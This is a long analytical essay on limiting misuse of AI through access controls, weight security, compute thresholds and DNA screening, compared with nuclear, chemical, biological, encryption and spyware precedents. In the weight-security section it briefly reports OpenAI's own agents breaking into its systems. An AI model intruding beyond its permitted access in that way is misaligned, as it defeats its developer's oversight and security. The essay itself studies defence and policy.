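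Controls on a closed model delay an attacker who can run open models roughly until a comparable open model is released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of six to seven months would end in October or early November. On that estimate, vetting and filtering gave defenders about half a year. That is plenty of time to repair a browser, but a hospital may need longer just to choose a replacement for an old computer system.

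Once open models catch up with a closed model, a filter on the closed model hinders honest users as much as before, while determined attackers can switch to an open one. The filter still stops people who lack the hardware or patience to run their own model, and it catches careless criminals. But the case for a very broad filter keeps getting weaker, so developers have good reason to review their filters on a fixed schedule.

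If developers of open models rely partly on distilling closed ones, filters against distillation could lengthen the lag between the two. If closed developers hold back new models for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November, open models will catch up with the best publicly available ones sooner.

### Whether publication would slow the race

Openness could also affect the race between developers. In Gan's model, companies race because each gains from getting ahead and counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If every company published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. Removing the contest would by itself cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 0.33%. Each company's research would also advance the frontier for everyone, so each would have to weigh the full hazard against its own gain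 from arriving sooner. Together, the two effects would lower the share to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases don't have this effect. First, companies publish late, so they keep a head start. By the model's formula, a company that publishes everything three months late still improves its odds against each rival by about a quarter. Second, companies keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

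Publishing weights also differs from publishing findings, because a finished model does not reveal everything about how its developer made it. The danger in Gan's model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, so the result leaves out what malicious actors would do with the published work. The result gives good reason to think that secrecy feeds the race, but it does little to justify releasing any particular set of weights.

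### When one mistaken developer is enough

A single developer can decide for everyone whether a capability becomes freely available. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that *n* developers are each able to release one like it. All of them mean well and study the question, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that somebody releases the model is

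1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Developers | Chance of release if *p* = 1% | Chance of release if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

With ten developers who are each right 95% of the time, the harmful release happens in about 40% of cases. This can happen without anyone being reckless, though commercial pressure would make it more likely by raising each developer's chance of error.

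Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all ten developers would err together, and the chance of a release would be only 5%. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 3% chance that a flaw in a shared test misleads all ten, and that separate mistakes bring each developer's total error rate up to 5%. The chance of a release is then about 21%.

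Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a less effective remedy. If the ten developers agree to release the model only when at least six of them think it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance of a harmful release falls from 40% to about three in a million. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the vote doesn't reduce the risk, because all ten make the same mistake. In the mixed case, the vote cuts the risk from 21% to 3%, which is the chance of the shared flaw. Developers who want to check each other's judgement therefore need different tests as well as more votes.

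Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others have decided. A developer that learns nine others have held back a similar model should suspect that it has missed something, but in a competitive market it may see a commercial opportunity instead.

A rule that lets any one developer block a release has the opposite fault. If a release would do more good than harm and each of ten developers has a 5% chance of misjudging it as dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will block it. This is a reason to prefer a majority vote or a regulator that hears all sides to a veto.

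### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. If the closed model is already available to the public, stealing it gains the thief a few months at most, so the obvious targets are unreleased models. The thief needs a way into the developer's systems, enough time to copy a very large file, and hardware to run the model.

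*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weeks and $10,000 |
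| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years and $1 billion |

Many of the measures are simple in principle. The developer stores the weights in as few places as possible, gives very few people access to them, and allows other software to use the model only through a narrow, closely monitored connection. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. Because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, such a limit can slow theft without blocking normal use. At one megabyte per second, copying a file the size of Kimi's (three terabytes) takes 35 days, which gives the developer about a month to notice.

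The inconvenience falls on researchers inside the company. Experiments take longer to set up, outside collaborators may lose access, and engineers have to get permission for things they used to do in a minute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of weapon. For models that could help expert teams make much worse weapons, it suggests roughly SL4 security, but only as an industry-wide recommendation. The policy would also let developers disregard thieves who belong to a credible safety regime themselves, because they would presumably handle the weights with care, an assumption that places a lot of trust in intelligence agencies.

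Model weights can leak without skilled hacking. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to researchers who requested them, and someone posted them online within a week. Staged access to weights is therefore much riskier than staged access to a hosted model, since one dishonest or careless recipient can permanently end the developer's control over who has them. Hacking is also a threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got into its systems, and a company that has trouble keeping out its own software would probably fail to stop a determined state.

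### Insiders

Insiders already have authorized access. An insider may be an employee acting alone, someone a criminal group has bribed or threatened, or an agent of a foreign state who applied for the job. Insiders don't always have to steal anything, because developers keep internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and employees can use them.

The standard precautions against dishonest employees are background checks, access only to what each job requires, records of what people do, and a rule that two people must approve anything sensitive. To see how much the two-person rule could help, suppose 100 employees can each reach the weights alone, and one person in 500 would abuse that access. The chance that the group contains at least one such person is 18%, while the chance that it contains at least two, who could act together under the two-person rule, is 1.7%. The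 real benefit is smaller, because a dishonest employee can deceive or recruit a colleague.

For the most capable models, Anthropic's policy recommends controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". A chief executive who could secretly direct such a model would have a great deal of unchecked power, and could overrule most of the people responsible for stopping misuse. For these models, Anthropic also plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for signs of problems caused by people or AI systems.

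Monitoring employees to prevent theft also reduces the privacy of honest employees. Records that reveal a thief can also reveal who has been talking to a regulator or a journalist, so a developer could use them to find a whistleblower. OpenAI's dispute with three employees it dismissed in October, whom it accuses of mishandling sensitive information, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell legitimate security from retaliation. Insider controls also tend not to extend beyond the company, and the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview had help from someone at a contractor.

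### Training a new model

An attacker who trains a model from scratch needs no one's permission and has no safeguards to get around, but does need a large amount of compute. A leading chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take a year on 8,000 of them. Renting the chips at $2 each per hour would cost about $140 million. The attacker would also need a team that knows how to train such a model. For now, these requirements restrict the route to states and large companies.

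Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Chips suit export controls because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Guest and colleagues recommend more broadly that governments keep large clusters of chips away from any malicious actor.

Export controls are an imprecise way to stop malicious actors because they apply to a whole country. Chinese hospitals and universities lose access to chips along with the army, which gives China a strong reason to develop its own, and American chipmakers lose sales. Smugglers evade the controls by moving chips through other countries, and companies do so by renting computing time abroad. Distillation weakens the controls further by letting a developer learn from a rival's expensive model with much less compute.

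The effect of the controls is hard to judge. Moonshot was only about three months behind the leading American developers in late 2026 despite four years of controls, so critics can reasonably say that the controls have failed. Supporters can reply that Moonshot might otherwise have been ahead, or able to serve many more customers, and there is no way to test this. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it works with China on safety. That may be sound policy, but it would also hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, just as looser rules would benefit the companies that sell chips.

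Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden ordered this in 2023 for runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Reporting takes an honest developer a little paperwork, but a malicious one would not report. The rule therefore works against attackers only if the owners of large data centres also have to check and report their customers.

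Every compute threshold also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 at least 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. If costs continued to fall tenfold every two years, the $140 million model would cost $1.4 million after four years. A government that wanted to control models that capable would then have to supervise small firms and eventually individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. It could instead raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, but it would then stop supervising models that were dangerous enough to control a few years earlier.

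Some dangerous systems need little compute. The drug-design system that proposed 40,000 toxic chemicals in 2022 used far less than any of these thresholds.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some of the most useful controls are outside AI models, such as the screening of DNA orders. A person who wants to build a virus from a design needs its genetic material, and laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009.

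The three-step attack in the discussion of uplift shows why screening works. In that example, the group had a 50% chance of getting materials and a 4% chance of succeeding overall. If screening cuts the chance of getting materials to 10%, the overall chance falls to 0.8%. If a future model then made the practical work certain to succeed, the overall chance would be 40% without screening and 8% with it. Screening cuts the group's chance of success fivefold in both cases, however good the model is and wherever the group got it.

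Screening DNA orders takes little from honest customers, mainly some privacy and an occasional delay. But a supplier that does not screen can sell to anyone, so safety depends on the least careful company, much as it does with open weights. Screening by suppliers also misses DNA that laboratories make on their own machines, and dangerous organisms taken from nature or from collections. Governments can narrow these gaps by making screening compulsory and extending it to the machines, though only within their own borders.

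Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the altered versions. They worked with the software's makers on a repair before publishing, and the repaired programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work as toxins. The makers will have to repeat this testing and repair as design tools improve.

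### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

If controls mostly delay malicious actors, someone has to use the delay to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues call this preparation societal adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm from an AI capability without limiting who has it. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, people get access to it, someone misuses it, the misuse succeeds, and the damage spreads. Controls on AI models target the first two stages, and adaptation targets the last three.

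An attack that locks a hospital's computers for ransom can be countered in three ways. Police cooperation between countries makes the crime riskier and so less attractive, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Defence makes the attempt fail, for example by closing unnecessary connections to the internet. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example through backups and a practised way of treating patients without computers. Screening DNA orders is also a form of avoidance, because it denies attackers material they need.

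Unlike filters, adaptation takes nothing away from honest users. Better disease surveillance, for example, does not hinder students and vaccine researchers the way a filter that blocks questions about viruses does. Adaptation also works against every route at once, including routes nobody has thought of. Climate policy already combines the two approaches, cutting emissions while building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of global climate spending.

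Much of the defensive work in cybersecurity is familiar. KBY Technologies reports that on 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. In a November post quoted by Martin, the agency said an AI agent can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Deleting such a key makes an organisation safer from every attacker, whatever model they use.

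Defence is much less promising in biology, because a lag of three to seven months between closed and open models is far too short. Vaccines take months to develop and produce, and improving ventilation in public buildings would take years. Where defence is slow and a single attack could kill very many people, society has to rely more on limiting access, even though those limits won't stop everyone.

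Filters and vetting drive away some of a developer's customers, but most of the cost of adaptation falls on hospitals, local governments and the volunteers who maintain free software. That cost is an externality, and adaptation could give developers an excuse for early release. In August, Anthropic accepted a small share of the cost by announcing a $35 million fund, about five hours of its revenue, for securing open-source software.

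## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Governments and companies have spent decades trying to keep other dual-use technologies away from malicious actors without losing the benefits. Four factors help explain how well they did. Control is easier when a technology needs a scarce physical input, when only a few suppliers sell what it needs, and when outsiders can see someone producing it. Control is much harder when anyone can copy the dangerous part at no cost.

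For AI, the answers differ between training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, and copying the finished weights, which are only a file. A precedent that fits training may therefore not fit copying.

### Nuclear technology and the Khan network

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. One way to enrich uranium is to spin it as a gas in thousands of precisely made centrifuges. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of sensitive equipment, but each country writes and enforces its own export law.

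Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, got round this system. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how foreign businessmen and experts, especially in Europe, supplied what Pakistani industry could not make. From 1987 Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. It also gave Libya the design of a nuclear weapon.

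Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, enough to make uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Each had about 100 different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts and divided the work among workshops in several countries. A Malaysian company, SCOPE, contracted to make about 15% of the parts. Machine tools came mostly from or through European countries, and the network moved goods through Dubai to hide where they were going. Many suppliers did not know what they were making and had little reason to ask, but those at the centre did know. In 2006 the Carnegie Endowment described most of them as well-off businessmen who exploited gaps in export law out of greed.

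Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, explains why export controls missed so much of the network's trade. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced the rules badly. According to Albright and Hinderstein, their membership helped the smugglers, because other members shipped goods to them with almost no check on the final use. Some of the equipment was good enough for the job but was not on the control lists. IAEA inspectors also missed the trade, because their traditional inspections were poor at finding undeclared sites.

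Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. They moved against his network in October 2003, when American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya but overlooked Turkish-made parts on board. Libya gave up its programme that December. In the Los Angeles Times article *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, the former American official John Wolf calls the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right". George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment disagrees, because Iran obtained equipment and knowledge while the agencies waited.

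The scandal led to stricter rules. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control its exports and to outlaw helping non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In May the Suppliers Group adopted "catch-all" controls, which let officials stop an unlisted item if they suspect it is going to a weapons programme. Germany had used this power in 2003 to block aluminium tubing for North Korea that was slightly too weak to be on the list. More countries also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires governments to report more of their nuclear trade. Blackford points out that nobody can verify a country's controls under Resolution 1540 until something has already gone wrong.

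Export controls may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons despite Khan's success. Blackford argues that Iran and Libya might not have needed a smuggler if established suppliers had been willing to sell to them. Those suppliers had exported no complete enrichment plant since the 1970s. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Nine have them today, though alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged others.

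Investigators could seize centrifuges, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy of the design files. Albright and Hinderstein warned that these files were easy to copy and hide, and could become the core of another network. But Libya had the designs and still needed a million parts to build its centrifuges, whereas someone with a copied AI model only needs to rent enough chips to run it. Uranium enrichment is therefore a reasonable precedent for controlling the training of frontier models, but a poor one for controlling trained weights.

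### Aum Shinrikyo's money and failures

Chemical and biological weapons don't require any material as scarce as enriched uranium, but they are still hard to make. The best evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put the cult's worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult recruited scientists in Japan and Russia, yet American intelligence and law enforcement agencies did not understand what it was doing until after the Tokyo attack.

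Despite all this money, Aum failed at biological weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes how it tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin and sprayed tonnes of liquid around Tokyo without, as far as anyone knows, making anyone ill. The head of the programme had studied virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. The cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either organism, but Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at a later step anyway. Some of the failure was due to incompetence, so a more careful group might do better.

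The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which killed 20 people in two attacks, 13 of them in Tokyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Danzig's explanation, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes skill that comes only from practice.

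An AI model can provide written instructions more easily than hands-on laboratory skill, so Danzig's distinction suggests that chemistry needs at least as much attention as biology. The distinction is also consistent with the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial. But Aum's members had no experienced person to consult when an experiment went wrong, and a good model might have helped them work out what they were missing.

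Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, argues from the longer record that people exaggerate this danger, and he judges the threat to be very low. After 2001, several public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, but no such attack occurred. Al-Qaeda's biological work achieved nothing. The Islamic State made mustard gas in 2015, the first such success by a non-state group since Aum, but the gas was of poor quality and caused few reported casualties, even though the group controlled a large city where it could work undisturbed. This record is strong evidence of how difficult the task was before 2018, when no attacker had an AI model that could help.

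### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

A government can hide a chemical weapons programme inside ordinary industry. The same equipment can make pesticides or nerve agents, and a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink is also an ingredient of mustard gas. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, counted roughly 20,000 chemical plants in the United States alone. Satellite images cannot show what these plants are making, so inspectors had to be able to go inside them before anyone could trust a ban.

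The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Companies that handle certain chemicals must declare how much they make, and an international organisation in The Hague can inspect them. The rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses. The treaty also covers any toxic chemical that has no legitimate civil use in the quantity produced, so a newly invented poison falls under the ban without an amendment. AI rules based on what a model can do would likewise cover new models without an amendment, unlike rules that list models by name.

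Part of the American chemical industry had lobbied successfully against an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but by 1978 the industry's main trade association supported a ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives several reasons for this support. The association's members no longer made chemical weapons and so had no sales to lose, they preferred helping to write the rules to leaving that to others, and opposing a ban would have been terrible publicity after the public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War. In 1989, representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity met diplomats in Canberra, where trade associations from several countries pledged to work for a global ban. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considers the industry's support critical to many countries'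 decisions to ratify the convention.

The companies even asked for more inspections. The negotiators had planned to inspect plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In 1991 the trade associations proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. Governments adopted a narrower version. In return the industry won protection for its trade secrets. For instance, a company can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and a government can agree in advance what inspectors will see at a particular plant.

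American opponents still fought the treaty. Critics cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues* warned of industrial espionage and said the treaty might affect 7,700 companies. A White House statement, reprinted as the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, put the number at about 2,000, of which 1,800 would only have to tick a box. It added that American firms could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, because members would restrict trade with non-members. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty unverifiable and suggested that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997.

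The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members by December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, according to Chemistry World. Eight countries had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, a figure from India's National Authority for the convention, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The treaty failed to restrain Syria, which joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. Inspectors can find violations but rely on governments to punish them, and Leitenberg blames Russia for protecting Syria at the United Nations.

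Frontier developers have more to lose from inspection than the chemical companies did. The chemical industry opened its plants to help ban something it no longer sold, while an AI developer would be opening its main product and unreleased research to inspectors. The precedent is most useful for rules against providing help with weapons, because honest customers do not want to buy that help. It is less useful for limits on the pace of development, because developers compete on pace. Developers could still borrow the chemical industry's methods for protecting secrets. The industry also pushed for wider coverage, which shows that a company may prefer a broad rule to a narrow one if the broad rule also binds its rivals.

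### The anthrax letters and lawful access

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attacks and later received a government settlement worth $5.8 million. It then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

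Leitenberg treats Ivins's guilt as settled and calls the case the outstanding exception to the record of failure. If the FBI was right, one expert who already had a dangerous strain, a laboratory and years of practice did what Aum could not do with $1 billion. The comparison supports checks on people with lawful access, in both AI companies and laboratories. But such checks have limits, since Ivins worked in a secure military laboratory and helped the FBI analyse the letters.

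The American response also had a perverse effect. The government tightened background checks and registration for work with dangerous organisms, but it funded a large expansion of biodefence research, which gave many more people access to those organisms. Frontier developers could make a similar mistake if they responded to theft or misuse by giving dangerous models to many defenders without monitoring their use.

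### The Asilomar conference and the companies that followed

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread a disease such as cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments until they understood the danger better, and as far as anyone knows, the scientists complied.

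About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, presented their conclusions. The participants agreed to postpone some experiments and to match precautions for the rest to the estimated risk. These precautions included sealed laboratories for the more dangerous work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

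The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the conference's agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. The conference so addressed accidents by well-meaning researchers but did nothing about malicious actors.

Commercial pressure arrived almost at once. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make bacteria produce insulin. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said that when they realised this, they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach probably endangered nobody, but it happened less than a year after the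 NIH issued its guidelines.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies could ignore them. In 1977 Congress considered bills to cover industry, and scientists helped defeat them. Companies mostly followed the rules voluntarily, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone within its borders. The work caused no known epidemic, but this limited success is weak evidence that companies would have kept following voluntary rules if the work had been as dangerous as people first feared, because the precautions would then have stayed expensive for much longer.

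Berg doubted that others could repeat Asilomar. In *Nature* in 2008, he wrote that most of the scientists of 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the politics of science, argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar is a bad model even for biology, because a small group of experts decided which risks counted and left the public out.

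AI researchers have nevertheless tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same place, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed. The biologists of 1974 had paused specific experiments for a few months, before any company depended on the results, but the AI principles did not halt any work, and the signatories' companies began racing each other afterwards.

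### Encryption that crossed borders in a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and dissidents use it, and so do criminals and spies. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export it. To sell software abroad easily, they had to weaken its encryption by limiting keys to 40 bits.

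A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker can try them all. In 1997 a student at Berkeley broke such a key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers. Every additional bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

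Strong encryption had already left the United States through PGP, a free program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 and that soon spread to other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and American courts ruled in 1996 and 1999 that source code is speech.

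Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The software ran on ordinary computers without special hardware, so officials had no other way to stop its spread. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

The export controls did give intelligence agencies some time. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, acknowledged that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but recommended relaxing them. The controls also made Americans less secure, because some companies sold the weak version to everyone rather than maintain two. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could still trick many browsers and websites, including the National Security Agency's own site,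 into falling back on weak keys left over from the export rules.

After the controls ended, strong encryption became standard in online shopping, banking and messaging. Police have complained ever since that they cannot read suspects' messages, and this has hindered some investigations, but few people would now give up secure payments to help those investigations.

Supporters of open-weight models often cite this history. The comparison partly holds, because nobody can stop a file at the border once it is public. An American ban on publishing weights would probably also face a free-speech challenge, though weights, unlike source code, contain little that a person can read. But the largest open models do not run on a home computer, as PGP did. More importantly, encryption is mainly a defence. A criminal who encrypts a message makes police work harder but does not attack anyone by doing so,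 while a model that can break into a company's network is a more direct danger.

### NSO Group and customers who abuse a product

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus, which can secretly take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. On paper, access to Pegasus is carefully staged. NSO sells it only to vetted governments, which are supposed to use it against terrorists and serious criminals, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

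NSO's customers also used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. In 2021 a group of news organisations published an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37. NSO denied any connection to the list. The company has said that it investigates abuse and has cut off several customers, but it loses revenue each time it does so. Israel also had diplomatic reasons to approve sales to governments with poor human rights records.

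The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. NSO struggled with debt, cut its staff and lost a possible sale to an American defence contractor after the White House objected. But it kept operating, and in October 2025 a group of American investors took control of it. By then the US immigration agency had a contract with another spyware company, Paragon. Governments that buy spyware have reasons both to suppress the firms that make it and to keep them in business.

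WhatsApp, which is owned by Meta, sued NSO in 2019 for using its messaging system to attack about 1,400 phones. Evidence in the case indicated that customers did little more than enter a phone number and that NSO's system carried out the rest of the attack, so the company could not easily blame its customers alone. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, which may have hurt the company more than the damages did.

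This case is encouraging for supporters of liability because a court held a supplier responsible for an attack its customers had ordered. But it took six years, and the plaintiff was one of the richest companies in the world. An American court dismissed a suit by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi for lack of jurisdiction over NSO. The reduced award is also a problem for Gabriel Weil's plan to charge developers for catastrophic risk through punitive damages. American courts seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the earlier example of his plan added 1,000 in punitive damages to a loss of 50, a ratio of twenty to one.

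A hosted AI model resembles Pegasus because the supplier keeps running the system and can cut a customer off. Such a supplier can lose control, as the Italian spyware company Hacking Team did in 2015 when hackers published its internal files. Within days, criminals were using software flaws from the files. The makers of the affected software soon repaired those flaws, so that part of the leak lost much of its value. Stolen model weights would lose value more slowly, because no single repair can disable everything a general-purpose model can do.

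### How far AI resembles these technologies

| | Scarce physical input? | Few suppliers? | Visible production? | Free to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | For whole plants, but not for parts | Partly | Designs only |
| Chemical weapons | No | No | Only to inspectors inside a plant | No |
| Biological weapons | A dangerous strain | No | Hardly | No, but a sample can grow |
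| Encryption software | No | No | No | Yes |
| Commercial spyware | No, but it needs unrepaired flaws | Some dozens of firms | Hardly | Yes, until someone repairs the flaws |
| Training a frontier model | Yes, advanced chips | Yes, for chips | Partly | No |
| Running copied weights | Some chips | No | No | Yes |

Training a frontier model looks most like enriching uranium. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argued that, with enough preparation, countries could verify limits on AI training about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements.

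But the uranium comparison weakens over time, because the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little. Highly enriched uranium also has few uses outside weapons programmes and naval reactors, whereas hospitals, banks and film studios all want advanced chips. Outsiders can spot a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but they cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. In that respect it is more like a chemical plant, which inspectors have to enter to find out what it makes.

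Some analysts reject the comparison with weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because it improves many other technologies and no country could keep it to itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. Their argument is strongest for copied weights and for models close to what is already freely available, and weaker for the few frontier models, which for now depend on scarce chips.

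Five technologies are too few to establish a general law, and these five are famous partly because something went wrong. Blackford notes that export controls usually succeed when a mid-level official quietly makes a decision, while their failures make headlines. The cases do support a narrower conclusion, that controls lasted longest where an attacker needed something physical and someone independent could check compliance, and failed fastest where the dangerous thing was a file that ran on ordinary computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention did well without a scarce input to control, but it had inspectors, and the chemical industry had little to lose from the ban.

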